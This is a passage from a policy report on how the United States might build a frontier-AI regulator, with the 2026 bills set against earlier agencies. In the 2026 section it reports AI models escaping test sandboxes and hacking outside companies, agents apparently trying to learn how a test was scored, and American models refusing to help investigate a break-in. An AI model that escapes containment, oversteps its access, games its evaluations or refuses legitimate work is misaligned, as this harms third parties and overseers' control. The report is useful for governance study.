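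The Congressional Research Service lists several tools that remain available. One is Senate confirmation, which could keep out a nominee with close ties to a single AI company. It works better for a commission than for a single administrator, because the law on vacancies lets presidents fill many posts with acting officials, but generally not seats on independent commissions. However, confirmation does not prevent a dismissal, and a Senate that delays a nominee leaves the agency short of leaders.

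A quorum rule bars a commission from acting unless enough members are in office. Presidents who wanted an active AI regulator would then have to keep several seats filled, which would give the Senate some leverage over whom they nominate. But a president who wanted a weak one could leave it unable to act by dismissing members, as happened at the NLRB. Without a quorum, the regulator could not block any model if the statute let companies release models unless it objected, as the 1938 law did for new drugs. If the statute required approval first, as the 1962 drug law did, companies could not release any new models until the quorum was restored.

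Supermajority voting would give the minority party more influence. On a five-member commission split three to two, a rule requiring four votes would mean that at least one minority member had to agree. The rule would have to require four votes even when seats were vacant, or a president could defeat it by firing the minority members. Supermajority rules can also lead to deadlock, as often happens at the Federal Election Commission, which generally needs four votes out of six. An AI commission with this rule would struggle to block a dangerous model if the parties disagreed about the danger. Congress could reduce the problem by letting the chair issue a short-term emergency order alone, much as Jimmy Carter's 1980 plan let the chairman of the NRC act in an emergency. The full commission would then have to vote on whether to extend the order.

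Procedural duties apply whoever is in charge. Courts can already overturn a rule if the agency skipped the public comment stage or ignored the evidence. An AI statute could also require the regulator to publish its test results, or to explain in writing why it rejected its technical staff's advice. A president could still order an approval, but the order would be harder to hide. Congress did something similar in 1957, when it required the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards to report publicly on reactor applications.

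These duties take time. The CPSC has issued few mandatory rules under the procedures Congress imposed in 1981. AI developers release new models within months, so a regulator that had to complete a long analysis for each one would always be behind. Publishing reasons after an urgent decision would take much less time than holding a full proceeding beforehand.

Congress could also delegate less by writing the main standards into the statute, including which models need review and which dangers the regulator must test for. A president could then replace the regulator's officials but not change the requirements. This would also answer part of Gorsuch's objection. The Clean Air Act amendments of 1970 specified how much car pollution had to be cut, and the 2024 Senate bill on AI limited testing to a few kinds of weapon. But a narrow statute becomes outdated quickly. If a threshold based on computing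 power stopped identifying the dangerous models, Congress would have to pass another law to correct it.

None of these tools protects the staff who run the tests. Gorsuch noted that a 2026 rule had placed tens of thousands more federal positions in a category without the usual protections against dismissal. If an AI regulator's scientists were in that category, a president could replace both them and the commissioners.

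### Money

Secure funding can protect an agency from Congress but does less to protect it from the president. An agency that depends on annual appropriations can shrink for decades while its statute remains in force, as the CPSC did.

Industry fees are a partial alternative. The law requires the NRC to recover most of its budget from the companies it regulates, but Congress still decides each year how much the agency may spend. The fees therefore save taxpayers money without making the NRC independent of the appropriations committees. They also give companies a reason to want a cheaper regulator. In 2024 Congress reduced the hourly rate the NRC charges applicants for advanced reactors. An AI regulator might depend on fees from even fewer companies, since only a handful train the most capable models.

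Congress went further with the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in 2010, letting its director request money from the Federal Reserve, up to a limit, without annual appropriations. Opponents argued that this violated the Constitution's rule on appropriations, but the Supreme Court upheld it 7–2 in 2024. The majority held that an appropriation only has to identify a source of public money and the purposes it may be spent on.

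The arrangement gave the bureau little protection after Trump returned to office. In February 2025 the acting director, Russell Vought, told the Federal Reserve that the bureau did not need its next payment. That July Congress cut the funding limit from 12 percent of the Federal Reserve's 2009 operating expenses to 6.5 percent, adjusted for inflation, in a budget law that the Senate could pass by a simple majority. The administration then argued that the Federal Reserve could not lawfully pay the bureau while the Federal Reserve was losing money. A federal judge rejected that argument in December 2025.

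The bureau's funding depends on a request from its director, and since *Seila Law* presidents have been able to choose and dismiss the director freely. Congress could avoid this weakness by appropriating several years of money for an AI regulator in advance and requiring the agency to spend a set amount on testing. A later Congress could still repeal the provision, but it would have to pass a law rather than just leave the agency out of a yearly spending bill.

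### A private regulator

Others want to leave most of the work to a private body. Their model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a nonprofit that regulates stockbrokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). FINRA can investigate its members, fine them and expel them. Brokers pay for it, and almost all must join to do business.

An April 2026 article in Lawfare proposed a similar body for frontier AI, with binding rules that the government could approve or change. It said that every major frontier developer except xAI already belonged to an industry group that could help set one up. A later Lawfare article reported that the idea spread quickly. Google adopted the idea in June, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called in July for a body that could begin work by the end of the year. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like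 Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported that the administration was also considering one and that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop the plan.

A private body could pay technical experts more than the civil service does, and companies could not easily dismiss it as ignorant. *Governing AI Without Agencies* adds that recent Supreme Court rulings have made agency rules easier to challenge. Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, argues that existing government systems can neither detect the risks of highly capable models nor judge the developers' safeguards. But the title of his paper, cited in Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026), raises the question of whether the courts would allow a private AI regulator.

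The constitutional objection is that Congress may not give private parties the power to regulate their competitors. In 1936 the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the largest coal producers set hours and wages for the rest. It has since accepted private bodies that work under a government agency, provided the agency makes the final decision. Courts still disagree about how much supervision is enough. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the SEC had reviewed the decision. An AI body that had to wait for a review before imposing its most serious penalty would lose some of its advantage in speed.

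Binding rules would probably also need a new statute. Fortune (2026) reports that the proposed AI body would be under the SEC, but the SEC's authority covers securities firms, and an AI developer is not one merely because it trains models. Congress has created similar arrangements outside the SEC, such as the private corporation that writes reliability standards for the electric grid under federal supervision, although Fortune describes the SEC as the only federal agency with explicit authority to delegate powers to self-regulatory organizations.

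Close supervision also undermines a private body's claim to independence. After *Slaughter*, presidents can probably dismiss the SEC's commissioners at will, so they could influence a private body that the SEC supervises. If the government appointed the body's board, courts might treat its members as federal officers, whom the president must be able to control. The Cato Institute (2026) describes how the SEC gradually took over much of FINRA's authority, so a body that starts out mostly private might not stay that way.

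Critics on the left worry that the supervision would be too weak. Steele (2026), a Roosevelt Institute article on the lessons of financial regulation, allows self-regulatory organizations only a narrow role alongside public oversight. The nuclear industry's experience supports this view, since its private inspectors work alongside the NRC, which can shut a plant down.

The Long-Term Stock Exchange, a private company, has proposed AI safety standards to the SEC. They would require annual independent examinations and public reports on companies' AI risk policies and safeguards, according to Traders Magazine's *Long-Term Stock Exchange Files Proposed AI Safety Standards With The SEC* (2026). But an exchange can impose such standards only on companies that list there, so a developer could avoid them by listing elsewhere.

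### The case for presidential control

Supporters of *Slaughter* say that losing independence makes agencies more accountable to voters. Roberts argued that when officials use power badly, voters should know "whom to blame—and whom to fire." He also quoted Elena Kagan, who wrote as a law professor in 2001 that insulating an agency from the president tends to strengthen Congress's influence over it. A commission that answers to neither the president nor the voters may still be influenced by the congressional committee that sets its budget.

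The history of safety regulation gives this argument some support. Presidents have always been able to dismiss the heads of the Federal Aviation Administration, the Environmental Protection Agency and the Food and Drug Administration, and all three became powerful regulators. The Atomic Energy Commission's members had removal protection but still kept troubling test results from the public. The Kemeny Commission thought a single administrator would be more clearly in charge than the NRC's five commissioners. A single administrator can also decide faster, which would matter if a company were about to publish a dangerous model that nobody could withdraw afterward.

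Sotomayor replied that presidents already had considerable influence over commissions. They usually chose the chair, shaped the budget and could dismiss members who neglected their duties. The FTC's priorities had changed from one administration to the next. For-cause protection mainly stopped presidents from firing a commissioner over a particular decision or for belonging to the wrong party.

That protection could matter more for AI than for older technologies. Voters can blame a president for a plane crash within days, but the harm from approving a model too early might appear only after that president had left office. Presidents also want American companies to stay ahead of China's, which gives them a reason to push for quick approval. But a commissioner whom nobody can dismiss might block useful models for years without facing any political consequences. The sponsors of the FRONTIER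 Act and the two other main AI bills of 2026 have in effect accepted presidential control, since their bills would put the regulator in the Commerce Department, whose secretary the president can fire at will.

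## Frontier AI in 2026

By December 5, 2026, Congress had not passed a law on frontier AI. Since Romney's bill expired in January 2025, AI models had broken into the systems of real companies, and the Commerce Department had forced one developer to shut off its best models for more than two weeks. Members had introduced dozens of bills to regulate or promote the industry, as Bullis (2026) reported in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*. The most serious ones would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, but they differ on who would lead it, what it could stop and whether it would have funding.

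### What happened, and to whom

In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking ability. The announcement alarmed officials much as Sputnik had, by showing what a technology could now do. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock 2026) dates a major shift in the Trump administration's attitude to that month. The administration had spent months dismissing AI's national security risks and had mostly tried to override state safety laws.

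In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI was testing the models' hacking skills in a sealed environment when they escaped and, without being instructed to, entered several outside systems. According to Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16 without knowing who was behind it. Five days later, OpenAI accepted responsibility and said it had "intentionally not enabled" safeguards during the test. Reuters reported that the models had also compromised a client of Modal, another technology company. METR, an independent evaluator, found in August that about 700 AI agents had joined the attack, apparently to learn how the test was scored.

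Other laboratories then reported their own incidents. Between July 30 and September 9, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models had broken into real systems during security tests. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had given the models internet access. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems. *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin 2026) describes an earlier case, made public in September, in which OpenAI agents hacked a German website in May and used it as a message board. OpenAI officials had known for weeks without disclosing it.

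None of these reports described a death or an injury. The main victims were companies, which had to trace what intruders had done in their networks. The harm was slight compared with that from Elixir Sulfanilamide or the midair collisions of 1958. But it was easier to establish than the harm from Cambridge Analytica, because the victims could describe the attack and the culprit admitted it. Developers also lost control of their own models in these incidents, which critics had warned about for years.

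People inside the companies also voiced alarm. In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives, signed the statement Pacing the Frontier, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides. They asked the government to support an international effort to develop the means to deliberately slow automated AI development. In September, the researcher Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic and warned of a rush to build systems that could improve themselves and destroy humanity. Evan Hubinger, a senior scientist who stayed at the company, put the chance that AI would destroy humanity within ten years above 10 percent.

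### A voluntary review and a sudden order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2. It set up a voluntary process for the government to review frontier models before release and explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing, according to *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026).

The most obvious office for such work is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's successor to the AI Safety Institute. CAISI tests models by agreement with their developers. No statute establishes it, so it cannot block a model's release or require developers to submit models, and the secretary of commerce could close it. Two of its most prominent figures, Chris Fall and Paul Christiano, had left by late July.

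On June 12, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department showed that it could stop a model without a licensing law. It used its power over exports to direct Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The directive took effect at once and covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so within hours it shut both models off for everyone. The department cited a national security concern that it did not disclose, which officials later described as a narrow jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. Some trusted partners regained access to Mythos 5 on June 26, and the department lifted the restrictions on June 30.

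In an August 4 letter (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026), five Democratic senators objected to how the administration had acted. They accepted that the security concern might have been real, but asked six senior officials which agencies made such decisions, by what standards, and how a company could appeal. They argued that customers who could not rely on American models would turn to Chinese ones. They noted that one Chinese laboratory's share price had roughly doubled after the June directive, though they did not show that the directive was the only cause. Hugging Face had also needed a Chinese model to investigate the July break-in, because American models refused to help with much of the work.

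The senators wanted a statute partly to restrain the executive branch, which could already restrict a model without published rules or an open hearing. Supporters of most earlier agencies did not have this motive. AI companies also have a reason to accept a regulator, since a known procedure may harm them less than another surprise shutdown.

In October the White House added a Super Intelligence Force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, as Hashim and Irwin (2026) reported in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*. By early December the force had told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by December 31. The president cannot create new penalties for companies that miss such a deadline, but after June they have reason to take it seriously. Hashim and colleagues say the administration's current approach is, in effect, approval before release.

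### The Great American AI Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act on June 4, two days after the executive order. It was the first major House proposal of the year. The 269-page draft also covered workers, cybersecurity and research, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Two Republicans and two other Democrats supported it.

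The draft would have written CAISI into law as a modest agency under a director chosen by the secretary of commerce. It would have authorized $100 million a year for fiscal 2027 through 2029 and let the agency pay technical experts more than the normal civil service scale allows. Private auditors licensed by the government would have checked the developers, who would have faced fines of $1 million for violations.

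In exchange, the draft would have overridden state laws on the development of AI models for three years, which proved its most unpopular feature. In July 2025, the Senate had voted 99 to 1 against a moratorium on state AI laws, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Bullock called the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but thought the preemption clause made it worse than no law. The leaders of a House Democratic commission on AI rejected the draft within hours. They said it "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue," according to Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*.

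A safety group also opposed the plan, telling Roll Call that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (*Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Industry and labor groups objected as well, and the White House was skeptical of any strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026).

### One line for an under secretary

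On July 23, two days after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face break-in, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the draft's main provisions on frontier models as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. It had three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) gives its number as H.R. 9925. Most of the bill was written before the break-in, so the incident cannot explain its design.

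The bill sorted developers into tiers. Any company that had trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations would have had to publish a report on each new frontier model. Companies that had recently spent at least $1 billion on AI development and had revenue above $50 million would also have had to publish a safety framework and undergo a yearly audit. Those that had spent at least $10 billion and had revenue above $5 billion would have had to hire an independent verification organization, a government-licensed private body, to assess their safeguards on an ongoing basis. Each violation could have carried a fine of up to $1 million a day.

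The secretary of commerce could also have suspended or restricted a model, even one used only inside the company that developed it. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, a provisional order would have expired after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the secretary made a new finding. The developer could have demanded a quick hearing, at which the secretary would have had to justify the order, and then gone to court. This power was much closer to the Federal Aviation Agency's emergency powers than to licensing, because a company could have released a model without permission and the government would have needed a reason to stop it.

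To issue an order, the secretary would have had to find a present or impending risk that the model would contribute to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The known harm from the Hugging Face break-in was far below that threshold. OpenAI would have had to report the incident as a loss of control, but the secretary probably could not have ordered the company to do anything about it. The bill would also have made these orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, which would have made another directive like the one in June harder to defend.

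The bill described the regulator in much less detail than the requirements for those it would regulate. It assigned almost all the work to an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a position it created in one line of its definitions. The secretary of commerce alone would have appointed this official, whereas the president appoints the department's other under secretaries and the Senate confirms them. The bill did not mention CAISI. It authorized no money, granted no special hiring power and allowed only narrow fees.

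The under secretary would have had 180 days to finish three sets of rules, covering safety frameworks, the licensing of verification organizations, and how much a developer could change a model before new duties applied. Even an established agency would have found this hard. The Consumer Product Safety Commission, which had a staff and a budget, took an average of more than two years to finish each of its first standards. The under secretary could have raised the thresholds for coverage but not lowered them, even if developers learned to build dangerous models with less computing power.

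The bill covered transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting, and would have barred states from imposing new duties on developers in those areas. States could still have regulated how people use AI and protected children. The restriction was narrower than the June clause, but it directly targeted safety laws such as those of California and New York.

In August Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia, one of the Democratic sponsors, pressed for a committee vote in September and for new language on containing models. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) linked that language to the OpenAI incident. Speaker Mike Johnson, however, signaled that the House would do nothing on AI before its election recess.

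### Three bills in the Commerce Department

In November, Trahan released a revised FRONTIER Act that fixed some of these gaps. It would create an Office of AI Security led by an assistant secretary, who would rank below an under secretary and need Senate confirmation. The revision would not override stronger state laws or set binding federal safety standards. Obernolte had not joined it by December 4, though Trahan said they were still talking.

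Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on November 19 and a discussion draft about two weeks later. Theirs was the only one of the three bills with sponsors from both parties. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs cited models that "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems." She called the bill a floor that states could build on, and Maloy also wanted to leave room for Utah to set its own safeguards.

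The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use or release. Models would have to meet federal standards, and the secretary of commerce could block one that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against other people. CAISI could also limit how fast a company's models gained new abilities and require human oversight of the research. Hashim and colleagues point out that these powers would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research.

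Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3. He had argued in September, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), that a law should put independent monitors inside every frontier company. Of the three bills, his most resembles the 1962 drug law, because a company would have to wait for approval before releasing an advanced model.

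| Proposal | Regulator | Who would check the models | State laws | Sponsors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act, June draft | CAISI, under a director chosen by the secretary | Licensed private auditors | Overridden for three years | Republicans and Democrats |
| FRONTIER Act, July | Under secretary chosen by the secretary | Licensed private verifiers | New rules barred in three areas | Three Republicans, three Democrats |
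| FRONTIER Act, November | Office under a Senate-confirmed assistant secretary | Private verifiers | Stronger laws stand | Led by a Democrat |
| SAFE AI Act, draft | CAISI | Government evaluators | Stronger laws stand | Two Democrats, one Republican |
| MONITOR Act, December | New regulator in the Commerce Department | Private verifiers | Stronger laws stand | Led by a Democrat |

Who tests the models matters as much as the legal powers. Private verifiers can hire faster than the government and pay more, but the developers they judge would also be their customers. Because of this conflict, the July bill would have Congress's auditors report every year on whether the verifiers were independent of the industry. Government evaluators would not have the same conflict, but CAISI would have to recruit enough of them to work inside every major developer, and in 2026 it had trouble keeping the experts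 it had.

The SAFE AI Act's other weakness is its timetable. The secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the act's provisions would not apply for 18 months. If it passed in early 2027, it would not be fully in force until the second half of 2028, several generations of models later. Until then, the secretary would be deciding on emergency orders with few test results beyond those companies chose to share.

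### Other places to put the job

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal turned part of their 2023 framework into a bill in September 2025. It would create a program in the Energy Department to evaluate models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A developer that did not take part could not release its model and would face fines of at least $1 million a day. The Energy Department has experience with classified work and weapons testing that the Commerce Department lacks, but little experience with the software industry. After the break-ins, the two senators asked congressional leaders for a vote on the bill, arguing that "industry-led evaluations are not enough" (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

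Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, went furthest with their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, announced in early September. The bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with listed "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Since 1945, Congress has built new departments mainly by combining existing agencies, and the government has few AI offices to combine. In November, Casar said a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI was a priority for the next Congress.

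Several smaller bills would give existing bodies more to do or put duties directly on companies:

- PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026) describes a June bill that would make developers report their models' dangerous capabilities.
- Senator Mark Warner of Virginia introduced a bill in July for a testing framework before deployment.
- Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, would require a "kill switch" that a person could use to shut a model down. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu cited both the Hugging Face break-in and the Commerce Department's use of export law against Anthropic.
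- The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would direct CAISI to track how well AI systems can do AI research on their own.

These measures are easier to pass than a bill creating a new regulator because they take little from anyone, but they would leave the government with more information about AI than authority to regulate it.

Anthropic circulated its own draft bill, which Politico published on October 16. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged it much weaker than the July FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make a dangerous release harder to prevent. That is a critic's reading, but OpenAI had likewise supported regulation in principle and then opposed a particular law.

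### Select committees and a commission

Some members wanted Congress to set up a select committee on AI before creating an agency. Lieu privately suggested to Democratic leaders that they create a bipartisan one if they won the House, Solender reported. In the Senate, Ruben Gallego of Arizona asked the leaders of both parties to create a select committee at the start of the next Congress. It would have members and leaders from both parties, subpoena power, and a duty to recommend legislation, according to his office's *Gallego Urges Senate Leadership to Establish Bipartisan Senate Select Committee*. Hickenlooper made a similar request after the election.

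Gallego's committee would investigate and advise on jobs, children, elections, privacy and energy as well as national security. McMahon's committee in 1945 and Johnson's in 1958 each had a narrower subject and could write the bill itself. Because Gallego's committee could only make recommendations, it would have to hand its work to the Commerce committees and any others that claimed part of the subject.

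The leaders of those committees have their own plans. Ted Cruz of Texas, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, has pushed for federal rules mainly to prevent a patchwork of state laws. None of the three newest bills would do that. His Democratic counterpart, Maria Cantwell, who would normally become chair when her party takes control of the Senate, set out six principles for AI legislation in October (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI*, 2026). In the House, Brett Guthrie, the Republican chairman of Energy and Commerce, has said he supports a kill switch for models that "go rogue."

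A national commission would be slower but would bring in outsiders. In 2023, Lieu and two colleagues introduced a bill to create one with 20 members, half chosen by each party, but it died without a vote. The product safety commission of 1968 delivered a draft statute with its report, but Congress did not pass the law until more than four years after the commission began work.

### The White House and the election

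Trump's position shifted back and forth during the year. On September 14, after the warnings from Anthropic and OpenAI employees, he called the idea that AI would destroy humanity "a HOAX" and asked why an industry's leaders would want rules that could bankrupt them. Johnson told CNN that Congress should "not smother American innovation." Within a month, the White House created its Super Intelligence Force, which was giving companies deadlines by December. These actions suggest that the administration objects less to controls on AI models than to Congress setting them.

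Senate Republicans were divided. The majority leader, John Thune, was reportedly working on a bill with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, but in October the two still seemed far from a deal. Some Democrats feared that Republicans would use the weeks between the election and the new Congress to push through a bill of their choosing.

Democrats won both houses in November, so from January they will choose the committee chairs and decide which bills get a vote. They will still need Republican votes to reach 60 in the Senate, and Trump can veto whatever passes. Every bill now pending expires when the new Congress meets on January 3, 2027, and its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

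## What triggers the creation of an agency

Seven of the eleven measures in the table took effect or became law within a year of the event usually credited with prompting them. This gives some support to the view, found in many accounts of American regulation, that Congress creates agencies only after disasters. But three of those seven events killed nobody, and in eight of the eleven cases someone had proposed a bill or a plan before the event.

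The table includes two laws that strengthened the FDA without creating an agency, and the Federal Radio Commission, which Congress created in 1927 with no disaster to prompt it. The day counts run from the event to the president's signature or, for the EPA, to the day it opened.

| Agency or law | Trigger | Deaths | Bill or study | Route | Days | Body converted | First major revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
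| Federal Radio Commission, 1927 | Court ruling | None | Earlier bills | Statute | 313 | None | 1934, replaced |
| Civil Aeronautics Authority, 1938 | Airliner crash | 5 | Earlier bills and a commission | Statute | 1,144 | Bureau of Air Commerce | 1940, split |
| FDA drug clearance, 1938 | Elixir Sulfanilamide | 105 | Bill from 1933 | Statute | 257 | Existing agency | 1962, approval required |
| Atomic Energy Commission, 1946 | Hiroshima | Tens of thousands, in war | War Department plans | Statute | 360 | Manhattan Project | 1954, private reactors |
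| NASA, 1958 | Sputnik | None | Hearings after the launch | Statute | 298 | NACA | 1984, commercial duty |
| Federal Aviation Agency, 1958 | Two midair collisions | 61 | Curtis report | Statute | 124 | Civil Aeronautics Administration | 1966, moved to a department |
| FDA drug approval, 1962 | Thalidomide story | Thousands of birth defects, mostly abroad | Bill from 1961 | Statute | 87 | Existing agency | 1984, generic drugs |
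| EPA, 1970 | Santa Barbara oil spill | None | Ash Council, after the spill | Reorganization plan | 673 | Parts of several agencies | 1970, Clean Air Act |
| Consumer Product Safety Commission, 1972 | Study commission's report | About 30,000 a year | Draft in the same report | Statute | About 850 | Small programs | 1981, slower rulemaking |
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission, 1974 | Oil embargo | None | Nixon's proposal | Statute | About 360 | Atomic Energy Commission | 1980, stronger chairman |
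| Department of Homeland Security, 2002 | September 11 attacks | Nearly 3,000 | Hart–Rudman report | Statute | 440 | 22 bodies | 2006, FEMA restored |

The number of deaths does not predict how fast Congress acts. The hazards that led to the Consumer Product Safety Commission had the highest peacetime death toll in the table, but the lag before Congress acted was the second longest. Thalidomide harmed far fewer Americans, and the drug law that followed had the shortest lag. Sputnik hurt nobody, but the Space Act followed it more quickly than the Homeland Security Act followed September 11.

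### Where to start the clock

Eisenhower signed the Space Act 298 days after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik. He sent Congress a proposal 180 days after the launch, and the bill became law 118 days later. The Homeland Security Act came 440 days after the September 11 attacks. President Bush announced his own plan for a department 268 days after the attacks and signed the act 172 days later.

Senator Kefauver opened his hearings on drug prices almost three years before the 1962 drug law, and the German manufacturer of thalidomide withdrew the drug more than ten months before it. The law came 87 days after the Washington Post's story about Frances Kelsey, but Kefauver's subcommittee had given the Post that story, so the bill's supporters helped choose when the 87 days began.

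For the Federal Aviation Agency, the answer depends almost entirely on the starting point.

| Starting point | Date | Days until August 23, 1958 |
|---|---|---|
| Rockefeller's letter about air transport | January 1955 | About 1,300 |
| Collision over the Grand Canyon | June 30, 1956 | 784 |
| Curtis's final report | May 1957 | About 470 |
| Collision near Las Vegas | April 21, 1958 | 124 |
| Collision over Maryland | May 20, 1958 | 95 |

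The 784 days better describe how long Congress took to respond to the danger of midair collisions, and the 95 days describe how fast it can pass a bill once a plan is ready. Congress can therefore appear slow or quick to create an agency after a crisis, depending on the figure used.

Congress acted fastest mostly where people had done the work before the event, as with the bills behind both drug laws. NASA is an exception because nobody had drafted plans for a space agency before Sputnik, but Congress could build on NACA, the existing aeronautics agency.

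### What the larger studies count

Famous cases are a poor sample, since people remember the agencies that followed dramatic events. Howell and Lewis instead used the United States Government Manual, the government's own directory, to count 425 agencies created between 1946 and 1995. Statutes created 180 of them, department orders 172, executive orders 43 and reorganization plans 30. Congress thus created three to four agencies a year on average. At that rate, some new agency will follow almost any disaster within a year, so the timing is evidence that the disaster prompted the agency only if both concern the same subject.

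Howell and Lewis also tested when presidents and their appointees act without Congress. When members of Congress were further apart ideologically, a new agency was 10 to 18 percent more likely to come from an order or a plan than from a statute. Presidents created up to 2.5 more agencies a year in wartime, and about one more when unemployment was high. Howell and Lewis did not include disasters as a variable, so their results neither support nor refute the idea that disasters produce agencies. They acknowledge that one of their models treats the agencies created as typical of all those proposed.

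Birkland's *After Disaster* compares earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and concludes that different kinds of disaster lead to different kinds of politics. In March 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled about 11 million gallons of oil off Alaska, and public outrage ended a fourteen-year deadlock over oil spill legislation. The Three Mile Island nuclear accident had less concrete results, which Birkland attributes to the accident's intangible effects and an already highly polarized debate. Even after the Exxon Valdez spill, Congress mainly gave existing agencies more power, as it had done with drugs.

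An event can attract attention without doing much damage. According to *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process*, an overview of this research, focusing events can reveal possible future harms as well as current ones. Sputnik mattered because it revealed possible future harms.

An event may explain when Congress acts without explaining what kind of agency it creates. Lewis's 2003 book argued that Congress is more likely to insulate an agency from the president when the two disagree about policy. Corrigan and Revesz's *The Genesis of Independent Agencies* (2017) tested a version of this claim on 68 agencies. It found that control of the Senate mattered but control of the House did not, and that Congress was less likely to protect an agency's heads from dismissal when the president was popular. However, party control explained little of the variation. Their 2017 article in The Regulatory Review,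 *An Empirical Analysis of the Establishment of Independent Agencies*, recommends combining statistics with case studies that trace the influence of individuals, such as Elizabeth Warren's on the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau.

Lewis (2018), in *Disentangling Whether Divided Government Increases the Probability of Insulation in Agency Design*, replied that the earlier study's sample was skewed. It left out agencies inside larger departments and most of those that presidents had created, and 53 of the 68 that remained had some insulation. He added that he had expected divided government to matter only when the opposing majority was large enough to get its way. But he conceded that, for four of his five measures of insulation, the data could not rule out that divided government had no effect. The evidence is too weak to predict an agency's design from party control alone.

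### How long agencies last

*The Politics of Agency Termination* (Lewis 2002) found that 251 of 426 agencies created between 1946 and 1997 had ended by the close of 1997 (59 percent, although the article prints 62). Herbert Kaufman had earlier found that only 27 of 421 agencies had ended, but his sample missed agencies that were both created and ended between 1923 and 1973.

Agencies that Congress founded by statute were about half as likely to end as those founded by executive action. The risk of termination rose by about 67 percent when the president belonged to a different party from the one in office at the founding, and it roughly doubled when one party controlled both the White House and Congress. Agencies founded under one party's full control were most likely to end when the other party gained full control.

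These figures depend on what counts as the end of an agency, which Libgober (2020) considers the main difficulty in the debate. The government rarely gives up a function. When Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995, for example, it gave the remaining duties to a new Surface Transportation Board. Many of the agencies in Lewis's count lost their name and form, but at least some of their work continued, as happened with the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974.

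*The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management* (Lewis 2004) also found that agencies insulated from the president lasted longer. Lewis argued that Congress has less reason to end these agencies because they stay closer to what it wants. He assumed that they stay closer, because nobody had a good measure of policy across agencies. His data also end long before the Supreme Court's 2026 ruling in *Trump v. Slaughter*, which took away one of the main forms of insulation.

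### The laws that Congress does not pass

All of these studies start from agencies that exist. Gould and Van Loo (2025), in *Legislating for the Future*, ask why Congress passes too few laws against future harm. They rely on a detailed case study of financial crises and have no dataset of their own. Rules to prevent a crisis impose immediate costs, mostly on a few large firms that can afford to lobby. The benefits are spread across the whole public, may arrive years later, and are hard to prove because nobody can be sure that a crisis would otherwise have happened.

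The Senate's 60-vote threshold makes new regulation harder to pass, and party leaders avoid subjects that divide their own members. Most lawmakers are not experts, so they rely on the regulated industry for information. For some problems Congress can spend money instead of regulating, which is easier because spending has obvious beneficiaries, but spending cannot do much to stop a bank from taking dangerous risks.

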